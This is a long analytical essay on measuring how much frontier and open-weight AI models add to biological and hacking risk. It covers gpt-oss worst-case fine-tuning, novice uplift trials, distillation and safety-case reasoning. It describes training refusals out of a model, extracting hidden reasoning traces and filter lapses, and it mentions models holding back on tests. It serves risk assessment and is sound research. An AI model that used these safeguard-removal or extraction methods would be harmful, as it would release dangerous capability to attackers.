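Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of an open model's risk, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI itself did so by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability.

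The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology, it trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning, and had it answer expert questions and find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. The team assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

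OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model that it rated below High. In biology, it also compared the result with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80%, not reached | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: find the error in a published protocol | 54%, not reached | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
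| Long questions on making a biological threat | 20%, exceeded | Lower | Level with all three, within noise |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%, not reached | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Not given | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not given | 3 points lower | Not compared |
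| Simulated networks, without hints | Not given | Both 0% | Not compared |

The 1-point lead over o3 comes from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on that test too.

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. The released model scored zero on the threat questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. So an attacker could get a good part of the benefit from the easiest step. Finding errors in protocols was harder, and gpt-oss still scored below the experts after training on that task.

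The hacking training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to weak general ability: the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Eight months later, Mythos Preview had largely overcome such weaknesses. The low hacking scores of August 2025 were therefore a poor guide to what open models would do once they became better at long tasks.

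An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would help, the team fitted a curve to the success rates:

success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try. If tries were independent, *α* would be 1. A lower value means retries help less, as happens when a model keeps making the same mistake. The curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching source code on their own machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

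### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. OpenAI later said it didn't ask outsiders to repeat the retraining because the work took so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

The review improved the study. According to METR (2025), OpenAI reran ProtocolQA after fixing an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and it added the protocols with planted errors to the training data. But METR could not get a clear account of which scores would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. The older o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests without receiving that rating, so the decision seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA, the fourth. OpenAI replied that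 it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores, but not how OpenAI concluded from them that the model was below High.

OpenAI considered only recommendations from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

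### Was this an attacker's best effort?

OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system, which few attackers in 2025 could have matched. It also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four points.

Even so, Wallace and colleagues list several ways a determined attacker could do better. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, while others have had better results with software that divides an attack among several agents. They also didn't train it on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, although gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not filtered the same way.

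The study tested the attack methods of August 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist. METR adds a case that OpenAI left out of its threat model, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, and an attacker could then use the improved model without doing that work. The study's retraining was a serious attempt and far more informative than a count of refusals, but its results can't serve as a permanent upper limit on the risk.

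### Were the comparison models fair?

OpenAI retrained only its own model and tested the three open rivals without web search. Both choices make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so they strengthen a finding that it added little risk.

The comparison with o3 is less useful for judging marginal risk. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. If o3's safeguards worked even moderately well, an attacker gained more from gpt-oss than the scores suggest. Scoring below o3 helps to show that gpt-oss was below High, but establishing that it added little risk requires a comparison with models that attackers could freely use.

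Gpt-oss would have added more risk relative to other open models if OpenAI had finished it a month or two earlier. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss did better on several tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art.

TroubleshootingBench also deserves more weight than the other tests, because its protocols came from scientists' own work and were not online, so no model could have memorised the answers. On this test gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models, even before retraining. OpenAI's conclusion that the release might add a small amount of biological capability is therefore more accurate than a claim that it added none.

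Test scores also don't measure convenience. A model that fits on one chip is easier to run and retrain than one that needs a rack of them, and Wallace and colleagues concede that such differences could affect the risk.

### Many small steps

If gpt-oss was only slightly more dangerous than the open models before it, whether that justifies its release still depends on what other developers do next. In a hypothetical example, the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skill, and novices could do serious harm with a model that scores 60. Each new release scores 3 points more than the previous best. The seventh release scores 61, which passes the threshold, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little.

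The ratchet objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

A developer can reply that holding back its own model would not stop the series. If one of the seven releases in the example never happens and the others still add 3 points each, the score passes 60 one release later. The developer would have gained a short delay and given up all the benefits of its model, such as private use and safety research that requires access to weights.

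The reply is sound for one developer whose rivals will release their models regardless. It fails when the rivals reason the same way, because each then uses the others' releases to excuse its own. It also fails if a release gives the next developer a better model to build on.

A fixed limit keeps small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely, because a model that crosses it is too dangerous to release however little it adds to the one before. In principle, OpenAI's question about whether a model reaches High capability sets such a limit. But it is hard to hold a developer to a limit that outsiders can't see, which was the subject of METR's unresolved complaint. A fixed limit also binds only the developers who adopt it.

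### How far open models lag in hacking

The August 2025 baseline is long out of date. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared recent open models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

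AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be somewhat shorter. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task, the testers asked again a few times, so refusals had little effect. A long attack attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was much weaker on the networks.

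The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long a closed release can add hacking risk, because an attacker who gets past a closed model's filters benefits only until an equally skilled open model appears.

| Closed model | Released or announced | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
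| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

Astra, which was well ahead of OpenAI's earlier models at exploits, would add risk for about four to seven months. Claude Opus 5 would add risk for a shorter time, between two weeks and three and a half months. It came out on 24 July with skills close to those of Mythos Preview on several tests. The four to seven months for those skills had started on 7 April, so an open equivalent would arrive between early August and early November.

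Once an open-weight model matches the closed model's skill, the closed model adds little risk, but the public is in more danger than before because attackers can use that skill without any filter. Defenders have until then to find and repair flaws using the closed model.

The dates also illustrate the ratchet. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was well below the High level for hacking. Seven months later, OpenAI applied safeguards for that level to GPT-5.4. Based on AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models, an open model of similar skill would arrive 11 to 14 months after gpt-oss.

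These are projections, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not repeat it. The Decoder reported in July that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacks, and could not complete the hardest stages of exploit writing. If the lag for such a jump were 10 months, as it sometimes was in 2025, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in February 2027.

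AISI also says its finding covers only hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, a similar figure from different methods. Neither figure measures the lag in dangerous biology, where developers may filter the training data and progress can be slower, as it was from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

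In the timeline, the open model's arrival is independent of the closed release, but distillation, which Fable's filters are meant to block, could connect the two. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when someone does it without permission from the teacher's owner. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has.

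A student model can learn its teacher's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, argues that this can happen even if the teacher never helps with an attack. OpenAI's models help customers with programming and defensive security, and a student trained on enough of those harmless answers may learn skills that also work for offence. A filter that blocks requests for exploits would not prevent this, because none of the requests would ask for an exploit.

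OpenAI is most concerned about reasoning traces, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. A final answer may contain only the repaired code, while the trace may also show how the model found the fault, which ideas it rejected and why. OpenAI hides the traces from customers and shows them summaries instead.

To measure how much the traces matter, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. Some copies learned from what a customer sees, including the summaries, and others from the exact traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the copies trained on exact traces generally did better on security benchmarks after this first stage of training. OpenAI then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan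 copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that after this second stage, the copies trained on exact traces did better only when they could use the most computing power tested per task, while those trained on summaries did better with less.

OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of hacking skill. The result supports this only modestly, because a serious attacker would be willing to pay for the extra computing. It also suggests that hiding the traces is a partial defence, since a student model can apparently make up much of the difference through practice. Comparing the two kinds of student measures only what the traces add. Testing whether selling ordinary reasoning passes on dangerous skill would also require comparing the student trained on summaries with the same model before that training.

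The gpt-oss study contains a small piece of evidence on the other side. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions to hacking challenges by a forerunner of o3, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve, even though this distilled hacking skill directly from a teacher model that complied fully. The training may have failed because gpt-oss was already nearly as good as its teacher, in which case a weaker student or a much stronger teacher could give a different result.

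Kimi K3 is the most discussed possible case of distillation. Researchers recovered hidden reasoning traces from closed models by passing the encrypted text to a smaller model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain words. They then gave open models the first few words of such traces. *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* in The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3 often continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had, while models from DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines did not show this similarity to Claude. The researchers say they "cannot causally establish distillation", and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 came from it.

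OpenAI has also traced an extraction campaign in July 2026 to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July, and notes that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. Requests made that late can hardly account for Kimi K3's abilities, since its weights were due for release at the end of that month.

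If Moonshot did distil the model, the outcome is partly reassuring. Kimi K3 was strong in general but far behind at exploits, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. The teacher models' filters may have kept finished exploits out of the answers, so the student had few to learn from. General reasoning would then have passed to the student more easily than the last steps of an attack. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers follow American ones even more closely, and that they could eventually replicate the hacking skill of the Mythos models.

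The companies that warn about distillation also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation as an important principle of open-source development. Neither side's interests show how much hacking skill a student model gains from distillation.

Developers have made the traces harder to steal. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended similar protection to its mid-priced model. But developers can't hide the answers, summaries and record of tool use, because customers pay for them. They can only look for accounts that collect them in bulk, and OpenAI already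 acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

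## A laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

The gpt-oss study measured how well a retrained model answered questions about laboratory work, but not whether a person with those answers could do the work. Doing it also takes steady hands, clean technique and the ability to spot what has gone wrong. These skills are tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a pathogen, a model could outscore experts on written questions and still add little to what a novice can achieve.

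The best way to find out whether AI helps novices do biology is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 novices.

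### What the novices had to do

About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the programme.

The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first task was to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble loops of DNA from fragments, and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

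The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more striking one afterwards.

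### The results

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The table gives the results for each task. Some of its success rates are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
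| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the interval for the difference includes zero on every task. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without, which would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. But the researchers made ten comparisons, five tasks in two sets of participants, and didn't correct for making that many, so one of them could easily look significant by chance.

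The AI group did worst at assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices have little knowledge to help them catch errors that an expert might have noticed. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they got the request right at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a dish without contaminating it.

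### Why the result doesn't rule out uplift

Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759 for the main outcome. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least four of the nine successes about 76 per cent of the time, so the trial offers no evidence that AI helped novices finish the core tasks. But 0.759 is not the probability that AI is useless, and it does not show how much help the trial could have missed.

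An interval for the difference is more informative. Its width depends on the standard error, which comes from each group's success rate and size:

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) = 3.8 percentage points

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, on either side of the observed difference of −1.4. It runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. This simple formula is unreliable when successes are rare, so Hong and colleagues used a better one, which gives the −9.9 to +6.9 in the table.

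At the upper end, AI would have roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

The trial does rule out a very large gain in percentage points. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. That gain of 15 points is far outside the interval, but the trial does not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, because so few people succeeded that even a doubling would have added only six or seven points.

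The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They estimate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success.

### How many people it would take

To rule out a doubling, a trial needs enough people in each group for the whole interval to fall below that level. The usual approximation is:

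*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*² = 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 × 6.19 ÷ 0.066² ≈ 175

Here *p* is the true success rate, which the calculation assumes is 6.6 per cent in both groups, and *d* is the increase that the trial should rule out. For a doubling, *d* is also 6.6 percentage points. The 1.645 allows at most a 5 per cent risk of wrongly ruling out a doubling. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of ruling it out if AI makes no difference.

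The trial had less than half that number in each group. On the same schedule, 350 people would spend about 54,600 hours in the laboratory. Ruling out an increase of one half, instead of a doubling, would mean halving *d*, which raises the number to about 700 per group.

These numbers are so high mainly because the success rate was low. If 18.8 per cent had succeeded without AI, as the researchers expected, about 53 people per group would have been enough to rule out a doubling. A future trial could therefore save a lot of money by giving novices more time or slightly easier tasks, though it would measure something further from the real threat.

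To learn more from the same participants, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect was positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The combined model is weaker evidence than the registered outcome because they chose it after the fact, but both analyses suggest a modest benefit.

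A modest benefit per task can compound over a project. If three tasks must all succeed and AI multiplies the chance of each by 1.42, it multiplies the chance of finishing by nearly 2.9. The model's estimate for the actual three core tasks is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI's poor help with DNA probably explains some of the difference.

### Newer models and work on a computer

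The AI group used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, which answer questions better. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Anthropic, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best model in the test's original study.

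The trial suggests that a model with a higher test score won't necessarily help a novice more. But wrong DNA sequences were one of the AI group's main problems, and a better model could plausibly get them right. Novices may also get better at using AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine, although heavier users of AI did not clearly do better at growing cells.

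Some researchers think such trials understate the danger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than claimed, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. This is a serious objection, because the models in the trial lacked accurate guidance for DNA assembly. But it concerns the quality of the instructions, and only another trial can show how many novices could follow them.

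Uplift is easier to see when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Most of the models dated from mid-2025, as in the laboratory trial. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large effect.

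On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without it and 22.2 per cent for experts. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices' results understate the capability available to them.

On one long virology task, however, AI made no clear difference: novices scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the key paper.

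Ten people without a science background answered the study's written questions over two months, alternating between AI and no AI, so those results depend on few individuals. Participants also knew when they had AI, which may have affected their effort, but a gain this large is hard to attribute to motivation. Together with the laboratory trial, the gain suggests that the AI of 2025 helped novices a good deal with knowledge and much less with physical work.

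### Trials of AI help for hacking

The first large trial of AI help for novice hackers did not find that it helped them as much as it helped Zhang and colleagues' participants, even though hacking happens entirely on a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes this randomised trial, which the American research organisation ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. In it, 157 participants less skilled than expert hackers attempted a series of security challenges.

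*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's follow-up (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that the uplift was not statistically significant. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. As in the biology trial, we can learn little about differences between the groups from a test that nearly everyone fails, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless for the harder work.

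The follow-up compared AI agents with humans instead of testing people using AI, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive hacking much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. When an agent can carry out an attack from a simple instruction, the user's lack of skill matters much less, but the study doesn't show how well a novice would choose a target, set up the agent and respond when it gets stuck.

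Those newer capabilities date from only about three months after the trial ended. A good trial takes months to plan, run and publish, so its result may describe models that attackers have already stopped using. This is a bigger problem in hacking than in biology, because better software doesn't improve a novice's manual skill in the lab.

A hacking contest suggests that AI agents help skilled users more than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports on 1,078 teams that had three days to attempt 36 challenges. Experienced teams with agents were considerably more productive than those without, but less-skilled teams did worse with agents. Only 120 teams used agents, and they weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern is still plausible, because a skilled user can tell when an agent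 is wasting time.

### What trials miss

A trial with novices can't measure how much AI helps skilled people or state programmes. Skilled people may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask better questions and catch mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A state programme may gain little relative to what it could already do, but even a small improvement could matter more there, because the programme has the staff and equipment to act on it.

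Each participant in the laboratory trial also had at most 156 hours, while a determined group could keep trying for years. But the work was easier than an attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The success rate for a real project could therefore be higher or lower than in the trial.

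Most importantly, the events that worry people are rare. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 would succeed without AI and three in 1,000 with it. A group of 77 people with AI would have no successes about four times in five. A trial would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to detect this tripling reliably. Yet if several thousand people made the attempt, the extra successes could be catastrophic. Researchers can study easier tasks or partial progress instead, but they then have to assume that a gain there also makes full success more likely.

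### Expert judgement about Mythos 5

Developers rely mostly on expert judgement to assess how much a model could help skilled teams. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it places the model below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic based this conclusion on automated tests, the opinions of specialists who used the model, and some small exercises that it calls uplift trials.

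In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but a group of three makes the comparison very weak. If, for example, five of the seven and one of the three had produced a workable plan, two equally capable groups would show a gap at least that large one time in three.

The biological trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but this reflects how helpful they found the model rather than how much their work improved. Anthropic describes no comparison group without the model, and every team's plan had critical gaps. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier trials, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, also found notable uplift.

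The specialists who tested Mythos 5 praised its command of the literature, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. They also found invented citations, arithmetic errors and overoptimistic plans. In chemistry, much as in the hacking contest, the model was more useful to people who knew more. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't test the biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

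Expert judgement has advantages over a trial. Specialists can assess the newest model within weeks, and they can consider the long projects and skilled teams that trials leave out. Nobody could ethically run a trial in which teams complete a real weapon. But experts can be wrong about uplift. Expert forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial, and the AI group did slightly worse. Anthropic's specialists had an advantage over those forecasters because they had worked with the model and seen its mistakes. They were also judging uplift for people who could correct many of those mistakes.

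Anthropic's conclusion is therefore believable, and it is a good reason to restrict the model. It is much less useful as a measurement, because "significantly" has no number attached and outsiders can't use it to compare Mythos 5 with its successor or with a rival's model. Anthropic could get closer to a measurement by repeating its harmless plant-disease exercise with more teams and giving the model to a random half of them.

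## What a claim of little added uplift has to show

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 largely on expert judgement. If the experts overestimated the model's danger, the company lost some sales and some biologists had to apply for access that they could safely have been given without applying. A developer that sells a model to everyone because it believes the model adds little danger would do far more harm if it were wrong, so it needs firmer evidence. The evidence it needs depends on why it expects the added danger to be small.

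### Three claims and how they fail

A developer can make an inability claim, that the model can't do the dangerous work even without safeguards; an access claim, that the model can do the work but users can't get it to; or an availability claim, that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

| Claim | What the developer has to test | How the claim usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model without safeguards, pushed as hard as an attacker would push it | Someone gets more out of the model than the testers did |
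| Access | The safeguards, under sustained attack | A jailbreak, a theft or a technical fault exposes the skill |
| Availability | The new model against the best one that attackers can freely use | The other model is weaker or harder to use than the developer assumed, or many small increases add up |

Anthropic made an access claim for Fable. In its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it conceded that without safeguards the model's hacking skills "could be misused to cause serious damage". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again gives the safeguards as the reason Anthropic can sell the November version to everyone.

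An access claim can fail without any attack if a filter is switched off somewhere, and attacking the filter in a test elsewhere can't reveal that. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* apparently describes the same lapse. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but the filters still covered less than Anthropic believed.

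For availability claims, the most direct evidence is a count of what the new model can do that no other model can. Help Net Security reports an example from Anthropic, in which an unnamed security firm compared Mythos 5.2 with other frontier models. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, one in six had been missed by every other model tested, and each of the rest had been found by at least one of them. Benchmark scores can't show this overlap, because two models with the same score may find different bugs. The figure doesn't settle how much uplift Mythos adds, since attackers may not have free access to the other models.

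Developers often need several claims to be true at once. For example, when Fable's filter blocks a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and this is safe only if Opus 4.8 adds little danger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this kind of interaction in its checklist of ways an argument can fail, and advises developers to check that separate arguments rest on compatible assumptions.

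### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapted the method to argue that a model can't add much to the risk of hacking. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Describe an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
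2. Define how much help is too much. Here the model must not raise that person to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. Choose test tasks that resemble the attack, and find out how well people in each tier do on them without the model. Those scores set the pass mark.
4. Show that the model, or a person using it, stays below the pass mark.
5. Show that the testers got the model's best performance and that the model didn't hold back.

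Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This shortcut is risky because a developer may not know which scenario is easiest for a model. Opus 5 lagged behind Mythos 5 at finishing exploits but did about as well on AISI's weakly defended company network.

Dividing attackers into tiers also misses some uplift. If a model lets an apprentice attack a hundred companies a week instead of one, the apprentice is still in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better framework would also count increases in the size and frequency of attacks.

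The conclusion also depends on every step being right. If a developer is 90 per cent sure of each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59 per cent sure of the whole argument (0.9 to the power of 5). The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues leave assigning probabilities to later work.

The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* covers other weak points. One is circularity, as when testers design a test on the assumption that AI lacks the skill and then cite the result as proof of that assumption. Others are key terms that change meaning during the argument and attackers whose abilities the developer doesn't know about. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future models.

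METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The finding, which concerned automated research and not hacking, may still be true, but it needs better support.

### Setting the limit before the test

A developer claiming little added uplift should say in advance which model it will compare the new one with and the largest increase it would still call small. Otherwise it can call any result small afterwards. Goemans and colleagues note that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, which is a reason to let outsiders approve the tasks.

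OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.6 show that developers can publish numerical limits. In one test, the model has to pick which one of five similar proteins binds to its target. OpenAI set the warning level at 30 per cent after surveying 20 independent experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below it. For hacking, the corresponding limit is the written definition of Critical, which doesn't specify how many hardened systems count as "many".

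The developer then has to test the model with its filters off and, ideally, with its trained refusals removed too. SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol used a version that OpenAI calls "railfree". OpenAI doesn't say that it used such a version in its main test of Critical hacking ability.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. They can reword the prompt, give the model more time, connect better tools, or train it further on similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues write that tools, supporting software and further training can dramatically raise scores. Published results for recent models show that the gains vary a great deal:

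| Change | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt to keep trying when the model stops early | Opus 5, ExploitBench flags out of 16 | 9.62 | 10.14 |
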